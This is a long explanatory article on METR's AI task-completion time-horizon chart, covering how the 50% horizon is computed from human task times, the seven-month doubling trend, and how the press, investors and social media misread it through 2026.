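# The METR time-horizon chart: how it spread and how it is misread

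## What METR measured and how the chart is made

The METR time-horizon chart is a graph of AI progress that the nonprofit METR first published in March 2025 and has updated with new models since. Each point represents one AI model. The horizontal axis shows the model's release date, and the vertical axis shows its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. The vertical axis is logarithmic, and the points for leading models since 2019 lie close to a straight line, which means the time horizon has doubled about every seven months. The chart became one of the most cited pieces of evidence about the speed of AI progress, and many people have read into it things that METR did not measure. Most of those misreadings can be traced to some step in how METR calculates the time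 horizon.

METR (pronounced "meter"), short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. An agent here is an AI model that can run commands on a computer and read the results. Donations fund nearly all of METR's work. It takes no money from AI companies, though several, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have given it access to their models and free usage. For most of its history, METR has researched agents' capabilities, meaning what they can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous AI research.

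### Why human time

Researchers usually measure AI capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems scored by how many a model gets right. Models fail most of a new benchmark at first, but as developers improve them, the best models eventually score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers call this saturation. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein said that people tracking long-term progress could see that the benchmarks of 2025 were far harder than those of 2017, but had to judge by feel how much harder. METR wanted a single vertical axis that would remain usable across the years.

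Picking a shell script out of a list of file names and rewriting a trading simulator to run on a graphics processor have no score in common, but they can be compared by how long each takes a person. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), called human time a common currency between very different kinds of task. In 2023, Richard Ngo had already proposed rating AI systems by the length of time over which they outperform most human experts at most tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper behind the chart, turned a similar idea into something that could be measured.

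METR chose to measure time partly because it differs from difficulty. Rein's example was that models could already solve olympiad mathematics problems that defeat almost everybody, yet often failed at errands slightly harder than booking a flight. A test made of ever harder questions misses that gap. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation may take about the same few minutes for people who can do them, although far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein agreed. METR wants to factor out expertise and get closer to something like the number of actions a task requires, though Rein admitted that this idea is hard to define.

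### The tasks and their lengths

The March 2025 measurement used 170 tasks from three sets. HCAST, short for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks, supplied 97 of them, in 46 families of related tasks. They cover software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and some general reasoning, and take people from a minute to around 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven research problems in machine learning, each of which METR counts as eight hours long. In one, the solver receives a language model whose internal representations of words are in scrambled order and must recover as much of its original performance as possible. The remaining 66 tasks, which METR calls software atomic actions (SWAA), are single steps that take one to 30 seconds.

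Kwa and colleagues offer these examples of what the lengths mean in practice:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick the shell script out of four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
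| 8 hours | Write custom graphics-processor code to make a tool for testing trading strategies about 30 times faster |

Software tasks dominate partly because METR's main worries about catastrophic risk involve software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. They are also easier to score, because a program can check whether code works. Rein pointed out that it is hard to write a program that checks whether a short story is good.

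METR added the one-second tasks late, so that it could measure older models. It had first tried the method on nine models from 2023 and 2024, using only HCAST and RE-Bench, and found a doubling about every six months. But the period was short and the error bars were very wide; the 2024 models alone gave a doubling every three months. Adding older models would not have improved the estimate, because GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored zero on both sets. So METR wrote tasks small enough for a 2019 model to get some of them right. It drafted 71 without running any AI model on them, to avoid selecting for what models happened to be good at, and then dropped the ones that more than one human tester failed.

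Every task comes with instructions and an automatic way of scoring the result, and the longer ones also come with starting files. Each task is meant to be one coherent piece of work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that carries the current chart, METR gives the example of someone solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row. This does not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide up the problems and finish in an hour. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

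METR then needed a length for each task. It had skilled people attempt most of the tasks and timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which for two times is the square root of their product (for three, the cube root, and so on). If one person finishes in 30 minutes and another in two hours, the task counts as one hour long, whereas an ordinary average would give 75 minutes. METR used the geometric mean because some people take much longer than the rest, and it did not want a few slow finishers to skew the figure.

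METR set the lengths of two groups of tasks differently from the rest. For 21 HCAST tasks, it used its researchers' estimates. The RE-Bench problems have no defined endpoint, so METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could and used eight hours as the length of each problem.

### From success rates to a time horizon

METR tested 13 models, released between 2019 and early 2025, on the same tasks. Nearly all of them used a scaffold, a program that lets the model issue commands to a computer and returns the output until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks that gave a score rather than a pass or fail, METR set the pass mark at human level. For RE-Bench, that was the average score of people who had worked for between seven and nine hours. GPT-2, the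 oldest model, cannot take in enough text to use a scaffold. METR instead entered zeros for it on HCAST and RE-Bench because GPT-3, which is far more capable, had scored zero on both.

Models succeeded less often on tasks that take people longer. In the blog post announcing its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR reported that the models then available nearly always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. The logarithm of human time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks in the success rate averaged over all the models. This is a strong relationship for such a varied set of tasks, and the rest of the method depends on it.

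To get from this pattern to one number per model, METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and P(success) is the predicted chance that the model completes it. The values h and b are specific to each model, and logistic regression, a standard statistical procedure, finds the ones that best fit the model's record of successes and failures. The base-2 logarithm, log₂, counts doublings, so log₂ 8 is 3 because 1 doubled three times is 8. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings from t to h. The formula uses the exponential function, exp, to turn that difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

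When a task's length equals h, the difference is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the predicted chance of success is 1/2. So h is the 50% time horizon, the number that goes on the chart. The steepness, b, sets how quickly the predicted chance falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has an h of 60 minutes and a b of 0.7, which is roughly what METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet imply. Its predicted chance of success is 67% on a 30-minute task, one doubling below the horizon, and 33% on a two-hour task, one doubling above. Two doublings away, the chances are 80% for a 15-minute task and 20% for a four-hour one. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, the task length at which the same curve predicts an 80% chance of success, which for this model would be 15 minutes.

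METR adapted the formula from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to analyse tests. Examiners who use the theory usually have to estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from the same set of answers. METR uses the time humans take on a task as its difficulty, so it only has to estimate each model's ability. That ability is therefore in minutes rather than an abstract score, and one model's horizon does not depend on how the other models did.

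METR gives less weight to tasks that have similar versions in the set, because an agent that can make a small crossword can probably make a slightly bigger one. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

The horizon h is the task length at which a model's fitted curve crosses 50% success, not the longest task the model has completed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, describes it roughly as the longest task in the opening lines of *METR Time Horizons*, but then explains the curve-fitting correctly. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, yet it completed some tasks that take people more than four hours and failed some short ones.

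### The line through the points

METR plots each model's horizon against the date its developer first announced it. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios, and the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Data with this range make a logarithmic axis almost unavoidable, because on a linear axis 20 centimetres high with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the top, GPT-3 would sit half a millimetre from the bottom.

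METR then fits a straight line through the points by ordinary least squares, the standard method of making the squared vertical gaps between points and line as small as possible in total. One can write the line as

log₂ h = a + s·d

where d is the release date in months from some starting point, a is the height of the line at that starting point, and s is its slope. Moving 1/s months to the right adds exactly 1 to log₂ h, and adding 1 to a base-2 logarithm doubles the number underneath. This holds wherever on the line one begins. A straight line on this axis is thus the same thing as steady doubling, and the doubling time is 1/s: a slope of one seventh of a doubling per month means a doubling every seven months. On an ordinary axis a straight line would mean something much tamer, the same number of extra minutes every month.

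Because the chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, if METR had overstated the length of every task by the same factor, all the points would be too high by the same distance, but the slope of the line, and therefore the doubling time, would not change. A task suite with too many tasks that are easy for AI has a similar effect, because it raises every model's horizon together. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon.

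Two points are enough to check the slope roughly. The doubling time is the number of months between them divided by log₂ of the ratio of their horizons. GPT-3, from the end of May 2020, has a horizon of 8.9 seconds in METR's data, a figure repeated in *AI Doubling Rate*, a web guide to the trend. (The original GPT-3 was no longer available, so METR tested a model that OpenAI advertises as its equivalent and kept the original date.) The horizon of o1, from December 2024, was 39 minutes, or about 2,350 seconds, which is about 264 times as long. Eight doublings multiply a number by 256, so the horizon doubled almost exactly eight times in about 54 months, or once every 6.75 months.

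The trend line is fitted to all the models at once, so the result does not depend on which two models one compares. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues used this fit to estimate a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. At that rate, the horizon slightly more than triples each year. They put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, at around 50 minutes in the paper's abstract and 59 minutes in the body, and both figures have circulated since. They also noted that growth might have sped up in 2024.

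Besides an exponential, Kwa and colleagues tried a straight line on an ordinary axis and a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. Both fitted the points poorly. More flexible curves could have followed the points more closely, but the researchers thought that, with only a dozen or so models, such curves were more likely to fit the noise than to predict anything.

The version of the paper in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has the word "Software" added to its title. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's o3 as the example of a leading model, with a horizon of around 110 minutes, and keeps the doubling time of about seven months. METR has since revised the measurement twice. In January 2026, it added more long tasks and named the result Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, 2026). It revised the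 measurement again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

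## How the chart spread through the press, social media and investors

METR released the chart on 19 March 2025 with a paper, a blog post and a thread on X. Two early critics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, wrote in *The latest AI scaling graph* that the thread spread widely and the chart soon reached the Financial Times. They praised the paper as careful about its scope but complained that METR had left the qualifications out of its blog post and tweets. Other people then made stronger claims. Marcus and Davis quote a post in which someone predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the "messiest" cognitive tasks longer than an hour. METR had measured software tasks, but the two critics saw no tweet in which anyone considered that other kinds of thinking might be different.

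The criticism is a little unfair to the blog post, in which METR also reported how rarely models succeeded on tasks longer than four hours. But the paper's original title did not mention software. Marcus and Davis also wrote that METR used 107 test problems, when it used 170.

METR added its first new points on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini. Marcus and Davis put o3's time horizon at 1.7 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than two months earlier, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. At a doubling every seven months, the horizon would have grown by only about a fifth in that time, so many readers concluded that progress was speeding up. One model is weak evidence that the trend had changed, though Kwa and colleagues had already raised the possibility in March. In July, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported a doubling every seven months,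 "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024".

METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, discussed the work in *Beth Barnes on the most important graph in AI right now*, a podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. The written summary first defines the measure almost exactly, as a 50% chance of completing a task that would take an expert an hour. A few lines later it calls this the "planning horizon" of AI models, which is a different idea. METR does not test planning separately, and Barnes said longer tasks might be harder for several reasons: they have more steps at which a model can get stuck, some need harder thinking or repeated attempts, and training models on them is more expensive.

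Other readers first saw METR's data in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It went viral, and its readers saw METR's measurements on a graph with forecast curves that extended well past the data. A thread on the forum LessWrong shows how some of them used new results. When METR measured GPT-5 in August, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted the model's time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. One reply called the 25 minutes strong evidence against the scenario's superexponential curve, in which each doubling takes less time than the last, because that curve reached four hours by the end of 2025. These readers understood the definition and quoted both success rates, and they used each new model's result to judge a forecast.

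### Claude Opus 4.5 and Sequoia's forecast

On 19 December 2025 METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to the chart, with a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes. If time horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5 onward, the figure would have been about three and a quarter hours. Some of the most alarmed reactions came from Anthropic's own employees. Grace Huckins of MIT Technology Review reported that a safety researcher posted about changing research direction because of the result, and that another employee joked about being scared and wanting their mother to pick them up.

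METR had announced the figure with its confidence interval, which ran from under two hours to more than 20, but people reacted to the central estimate. A reader who took the interval into account could still have thought the model was a large advance, but could not have said how large.

Four weeks later the chart appeared in *2026: This is AGI*, an investment thesis that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published on 14 January 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most of what a skilled person can. The thesis claims no authority to define AGI technically and offers an investor's definition, "the ability to figure things out", which it says takes knowledge, reasoning and the ability to keep trying until something works. It credits the knowledge to the training behind ChatGPT in 2022 and the reasoning to OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In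 its view, coding agents such as Claude Code had gained the ability to keep trying within the previous few weeks, so AGI had arrived.

In their example, a startup founder asks an agent to find someone to run developer relations. The agent searches LinkedIn, finds job titles uninformative, and turns to conference talks on YouTube. It then checks the speakers' social media accounts, narrows the list to three people, rules out two and drafts an email to the third. The whole task takes 31 minutes. They concede that agents still invent facts, lose context and sometimes confidently take the wrong approach.

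Sequoia used the chart as evidence of where agents are heading, though its argument does not depend on METR. Extrapolating from METR's seven-month doubling, Sequoia projected that by 2028 agents would "reliably" do work that takes an expert a day, by 2034 work that takes a year, and by 2037 work that takes a century.

Sequoia did not give a success rate, but its starting point suggests a fairly cautious one. The post says AI could work reliably for about 30 minutes in January 2026, close to the 80% time horizon METR had reported for GPT-5. Getting from 30 minutes to an eight-hour day takes four doublings, which at seven months each would end in May 2028. If Sequoia had started from Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon, the eight-hour day would have been less than one doubling away.

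Sequoia was inconsistent about whose time it was counting. Its projection correctly referred to tasks that take human experts a day. Elsewhere in the post, agents "work autonomously for hours at a time", and the 31 minutes in the recruiting story are the agent's own working time. METR's axis measures how long a task takes a person, who might need days to do that search. Sequoia also left out that METR's tasks were mostly software, while its own examples of agents ready for hire included a medical specialist, a law-firm associate and a recruiter. A working century is about 200,000 hours, more than 6,000 times the length of the longest tasks in METR's original suite.

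### Explainers, and the word "reliably"

By then the chart also had prominent critics. In January the AI researcher Nathan Witkin published a widely circulated attack on METR's methods, and on 5 February MIT Technology Review ran an explainer by Huckins titled "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told Huckins that people were reading too much into the graph in "a bunch of ways". In its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR called the article "particularly nuanced" on what the time horizon is and how people misunderstand it.

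On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon of about 12 hours was another jump. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who had since joined METR, had predicted in mid-January that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) now thought that forecast much too conservative. The post is a good example of using the chart without relying on any single number, because Cotra also warned that the 12-hour estimate was noisy, since the suite had few very long tasks and METR had only estimated the length of many of them.

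In *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) argued that a measure loses precision when it becomes a meme, because people attach meanings to it that its makers never intended. The first myth Thompson lists is that the chart measures AI's ability to take over all human jobs. Thompson also thought a more careful reading would disappoint both camps, since AI would turn out to be more chaotic than skeptics believe and less important to the economy than most boosters predict.

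Thompson's opening explains that the vertical axis uses the time people take, then says Anthropic's latest model can complete computing tasks that take humans more than 14 hours. It doesn't mention that the figure refers to success half the time. METR had announced a number that high in February, but on 3 March it corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting, and Cotra's 12-hour figure came two days later. Thompson's essay, published on 17 March, still used the February number.

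The New York Times profiled METR in April 2026, and the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted the article as *How do you measure an AI boom?*. The reporter was fairly careful, explaining that the tasks cover only programming and AI research, and that the chart does not measure how many jobs AI could displace or how likely an AI takeover is. The reporter also described Witkin's critique and METR's own trial of AI coding tools, in which developers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster when they were actually 19% slower.

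The Times article does not mention the 50% success rate. It said the length of task that an agent could complete "reliably" was doubling about every seven months. That does not match METR's definition, because an agent that fails half the time is not reliable in the ordinary sense. METR's own wording may have contributed, since its web page describes the time horizon as the task length at which an agent succeeds "with a given level of reliability", which a writer could easily shorten to "reliably".

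The Times made its claim about reliability when giving a doubling time of seven months. That figure holds despite the error, because METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. But a reader who went on from the article to the chart and read off a number of hours would be misled. Calling the 50% time horizon reliable would be a serious overstatement, since for GPT-5 the 80% horizon was less than a fifth as long.

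In another passage, the Times described the question behind the chart as how long agents "could work before getting stuck", which again suggests that the chart measures how long the agent works. The article's claims about money are also stronger than its evidence. It reports that companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in hopes of keeping the chart's line rising, but it names no company that gave this as a reason. The Times attributed the remark that the chart is holding up the global stock market to unnamed people and called it a slight exaggeration.

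### A four-month doubling that METR did not report

METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026, and a new error appeared the same day. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of other outlets' stories, cited MIT Technology Review as saying that METR's original plot showed task length doubling every four months. The site's longer article, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), repeated the figure without attribution. On 22 November, in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) wrote on the technology site Paktechstan that the original chart had shown a doubling "roughly every four months".

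Kwa and colleagues originally estimated a doubling time of seven months, and four months is well below their confidence interval. METR repeated the seven-month figure in January 2026 when it described its original data. Four months is also inconsistent with the points on the chart. If the time horizon had doubled every four months from GPT-3's 8.9 seconds in May 2020, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have reached more than 40 hours in February 2025, but METR measured 59 minutes.

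Newsroom America paraphrased the magazine instead of quoting it, so either could have introduced the mistake. It probably came from METR's remark that growth might have sped up to a doubling every four months in 2024. Later models made that faster rate seem more likely, and by spring 2026 Thompson and the Times were both giving the current doubling time as three to four months. Someone then seems to have attributed the recent rate to the old chart.

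This error hides the acceleration. Faisal also passed on a report from The Information that the time horizon was now doubling about every 3.6 months. That is about half the original doubling time of seven months, but it looks like little change if the original is given as four.

On other points, the November coverage was more cautious than earlier coverage. Kinniment and colleagues had written in their title that capabilities were "getting harder to measure", and reporters wrote at length about work that a program cannot score. In one test, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reporters also noted that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as borderline above its bar for designing evaluations, up from clearly below it a year earlier. Sayash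 Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized AI hype, welcomed the broader tests. Faisal put the models' failure on judgment in the headline, but the same headline described AI finishing a week's worth of human work, without giving a success rate or mentioning software.

The technology writer Ramez Naam responded the next day with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), which correctly explained that the chart counts human time and that METR reports both 50% and 80% success. However, the comparison behind the title is mostly with other people's extensions of METR's work. Forecasters had estimated METR time horizons from scores on a separate index of AI capability. Naam found that, at 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as the task lengths OpenAI had measured in its own daily work. This seriously challenges the extrapolations but is weaker evidence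 that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

### Why the chart traveled

The chart measures tasks in hours of human work, which readers can understand even if they have never heard of a benchmark. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, said that with most AI tests it is hard to tell intuitively whether a result matters, and Barnes presented human time as a way to give the vertical axis a meaning. Marcus and Davis thought this familiarity was deceptive. They could not see where songwriting should go on such an axis, since Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon while Leonard Cohen spent about half a decade, on and off, on "Hallelujah".

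The line is also unusually straight, which makes it easy to extend, as Sequoia did. Barnes told the Times that METR had not expected such a clear trend. Both the Times and Thompson compared it to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate, which suggests to readers that the trend will continue.

METR kept adding models to the chart after publishing it. Its log records additions on 14 dates between April 2025 and May 2026, an average of one a month. Each addition gave the press and social media a new number to discuss, and the Times reported that AI companies were competing over their scores. METR warns that its list is incomplete because it doesn't have the capacity to test every major release. As of early September 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had no published time horizon.

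People who disagreed about what the chart meant still had a reason to share it. Sequoia told founders that a doubling of the time horizon every seven months had made their ambitious plans realistic. 80,000 Hours cited the same figure to listeners of an interview in which Barnes said that people should be very alarmed. The Times compared the chart to a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblots.

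### METR's corrections

On 22 January 2026, eight days after Sequoia's post, Thomas Kwa published a note on METR's website about the limits of the measure. Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, reported often seeing the work misinterpreted and thought many people overstated its precision and drew conclusions the evidence did not fully support. The note first addresses the confusion between the time tasks take humans and the time an AI can work alone, then covers precision, differences between fields, reliability and the dangers of extending the line to months or years.

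In the note, Kwa still defended the long-run trend, in which the time horizon doubles every six to seven months, and the projection that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2030. Kwa considered these the most important numbers in the paper, ahead of any particular model's score, but most of the public excitement had been about the latest score.

METR moved the chart to its own web page on 6 February, the day after the MIT Technology Review explainer. In the page's FAQ, METR rejects several misreadings: that the time horizon is the length of time an agent can act on its own, that an eight-hour time horizon means AI can automate all jobs, and that a two-hour one covers every intellectual task a person can do in two hours. In May 2026, METR added a warning beside the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

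Kwa did not expect any of this to help much, and told Huckins that the "hype machine" would strip out the caveats whatever METR did. Coverage since then has been mixed. Thompson read METR's explanations, spoke to its staff and wrote an essay about the misunderstandings. The Times reporter spent an afternoon in METR's office and included several of its caveats, but still used the word "reliably" and left out the success rate.

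### How common the misreadings are

Nobody appears to have counted how often people make each mistake. Kwa's "often" and Von Arx's "a bunch of ways" are the impressions of people who built the chart and see a lot of commentary on it. METR's list of questions shows which confusions METR thought worth answering, but not how many people have them. Marcus and Davis reported only on the tweets they happened to see.

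Sequoia, the Times and Newsroom America all explained that task length refers to how long people take, but none mentioned that the time horizon marks success only half the time. This weakly suggests that writers are more likely to leave out the success rate than the meaning of the hours, even though METR's list of questions and Kwa's note both begin with the hours. Three prominent pieces are too few to establish which omission is more common, and they don't show what readers understood. A proper count would need a sample of articles and posts chosen without regard to their errors, and a survey asking people what they think a five-hour time horizon means.

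## Whose hours the vertical axis counts

In a January 2026 note published by METR, Thomas Kwa describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labor that AI can replace with a 50% success rate. "Serial" means that each step depends on the ones before it. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of nearly five hours therefore refers to human working time, but many people have read it as how long the model can work alone. Huckins reported that Kwa had seen this mistake so often that he put the correction at the very top of the note.

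METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer actions because they can often write a program in one go and need to look up less, and many also write code faster than an engineer can. METR doesn't publish exact running times, which vary a lot depending on the scaffold and the company hosting the model.

Two Berkeley statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the method also doesn't account for how long the AI takes. An agent that solves a five-hour task in 20 minutes gets the same credit as one that takes all afternoon, provided both stay within METR's limits.

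A long run can even be a bad sign. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the agent had kept repeating an action that wasn't working. An agent like that could run for many hours without increasing its time horizon.

The two kinds of hours can differ widely. When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, it said it had seen the model stay focused for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks. The next day, METR added the model to its chart with a time horizon of a little under two hours. Someone who took both figures as running times would wrongly conclude that Anthropic or METR was off by a factor of more than 15.

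The two figures don't contradict each other. Anthropic reported how long the agent worked in the longest runs it had observed, and gave no success rate. METR estimated how long people would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The 30-hour figure is still hard to interpret. If the agent worked several times faster than a person, 30 productive hours on one connected problem would amount to more than 100 hours of human work, far more than one would expect from METR's measurement. The runs may have been rare successes, they may have been slow, or they may have consisted of many smaller jobs.

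### What counts as one task

METR counts a task as long only if it is hard to divide into independent pieces. In METR's own example, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make one long task. Neither does a search for a few facts hidden in ten million words, since many people, or many copies of a model, could each search part of the text.

An agent that spends a weekend fixing a hundred unrelated bugs, each of which would take an engineer an hour, may be very useful, but it has only demonstrated success on one-hour tasks. Many real projects fall somewhere between a collection of unrelated short tasks and a single long one. For example, separate teams can write the parts of a large program, but someone who knows what the teams did has to make the parts work together.

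### A skilled newcomer

The hours on the axis also depend on which person METR times. Rein told AXRP that timing random people would give useless figures, because they don't do this kind of work. METR looks for people who might plausibly be given the task in a job. Their times still vary widely. Rein's example was a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small data file, which might take an experienced data scientist a few minutes and someone more junior 15 to 30 minutes.

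METR's contractors were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could. (For the tasks lasting only seconds, METR timed its own employees.)

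These people knew their field but not the project. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean what an experienced employee knows that isn't in the task description and that most outside experts wouldn't know. Someone who maintains a piece of software knows the code, remembers its earlier bugs, can guess where a new one comes from, and knows whether their employer would want a quick patch or a thorough repair. A contractor has to work these things out or do without them. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours.

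METR tested how much context matters on five issues from its own unpublished code, which its staff had needed to fix anyway. Contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. Three AI models given the same issues did worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted, but their results were consistent with the contractors' times. Five issues are very few, but this is the best evidence that the time horizon describes the work of a newcomer.

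At those ratios, a repair that takes a contractor five hours would take a maintainer between 17 minutes and an hour. An agent five times as fast as the contractor would take an hour, so it might finish no sooner than the maintainer.

The conversion matters more when it goes from the hours of an engineer who knows the code to those of a contractor. Suppose an engineer has a repair on familiar code that will take five hours, and gives it to an agent with a five-hour time horizon, expecting an even chance of success. A contractor would need 25 to 90 hours for the same job, so it is two to four doublings above the agent's horizon. If the agent's success rate falls with task length about as steeply as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, METR's formula gives it roughly a 16% chance of success at 25 hours and 5% at 90.

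In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin treats the result as near-proof that METR's human times are inflated, and suggests that an engineer with more relevant expertise might finish a "five-hour" task in only one hour. Witkin also cites an appendix in which METR reviewed recordings of 50 human attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the recordings, they spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they needed to know, such as how to forward a network port.

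Some inflation is likely, and METR writes that its estimates probably overstate how long an expert would take. But the ratio of 5 to 18 comes from ordinary maintenance work, where inside knowledge helps a great deal. METR designed its tasks to need little of that knowledge, so a maintainer's advantage on them should be smaller. Kwa and colleagues also think their contractors are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which would push the estimates in the opposite direction. Nobody has measured the net effect.

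*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that if METR's human times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A five-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 2.2 to 11.5 hours.

The maintainer's advantage probably shrinks as tasks get longer. If a newcomer has to study the code for nine hours before making a one-hour repair, the job takes them ten times as long as it would take a maintainer. On a job that takes the maintainer 90 hours, the same nine hours of study add only 10%. Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *interpreting the metr time horizons post*, expected the gap to narrow in this way, though one was unsure how a forecast should allow for it. Another argued that the gap would, in the meantime, make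 AIs with time horizons of 8 to 32 hours substantially less useful.

An uneven gap could also change the doubling time, which an error of the same proportion on every task would not. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happened when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source software. Its task lengths are estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code. The time horizon on those tasks doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. The estimates were especially low compared with contractors' times on the easiest repairs, which lowers the horizons of weaker models most and makes the trend line steeper.

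Witkin expects the opposite. True specialists couldn't finish very short tasks much faster, but they might finish the long ones far sooner, which would flatten the line. The doubling time never moved by more than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, but the available data could not be used to test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people.

### The missing word

In the summary of its launch post, METR proposed measuring AI by "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". A reader who saw only that phrase could reasonably have thought it meant the agent's working time. The summary's last sentence refers to tasks that "take humans days or weeks", but a reader has to get that far and then apply it to the earlier phrase.

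Witkin calls METR's announcement on X misleading science communication and considers the blog post barely better. In Witkin's view, METR found out whether AI can sometimes complete contrived software tasks, and it was not justified in generalizing about "humans" from a few contractors, whom it paid by the hour and recruited mostly through its staff's professional contacts.

The charge is partly fair. In the METR paper, the caption under the chart follows "the length of tasks" with a parenthesis explaining that the length is based on human professionals' time, but people are more likely to repeat a short phrase than a caption. METR seems to have learned from this, since its July 2025 study of other domains puts the same explanation into its opening definition. The complaint about "humans" is weaker, because a measure of software work has to use people who can do it, and few readers would imagine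 that METR had timed the general public.

Huckins asked Kwa what information to add to the copies of the chart that circulate online, and Kwa suggested adding the word "human" wherever they mention the time a task takes. That small change would deal with the confusion about running time, but readers still wouldn't know which human is meant. METR now uses the phrase "human expert" on its website, which may even make them think of the maintainer. Joel Becker of METR has explained the difference in a talk to software engineers. According to the summary by AI Engineer, the conference's organizer, an expert who is new to a task is a different baseline from one who knows the work well and may finish much faster.

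In March 2026, Cotra gave a nearly complete description, writing that Opus 4.5 had roughly an even chance of completing a software task that would take a human engineer about five hours. The description omits only that the engineer is unfamiliar with the project. A sentence like that is too long for an axis label, though, and the misreadings have continued. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review still described the original chart as often misinterpreted and attributed this to the complexity of its measures.

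### Whether longer means harder

Readers who know whose hours these are may still doubt that they measure difficulty. Deborah Raji, who studies AI evaluation at the University of California, Berkeley, told Huckins that a task isn't necessarily harder because it takes longer. For example, copying out a long list takes a while but is easy.

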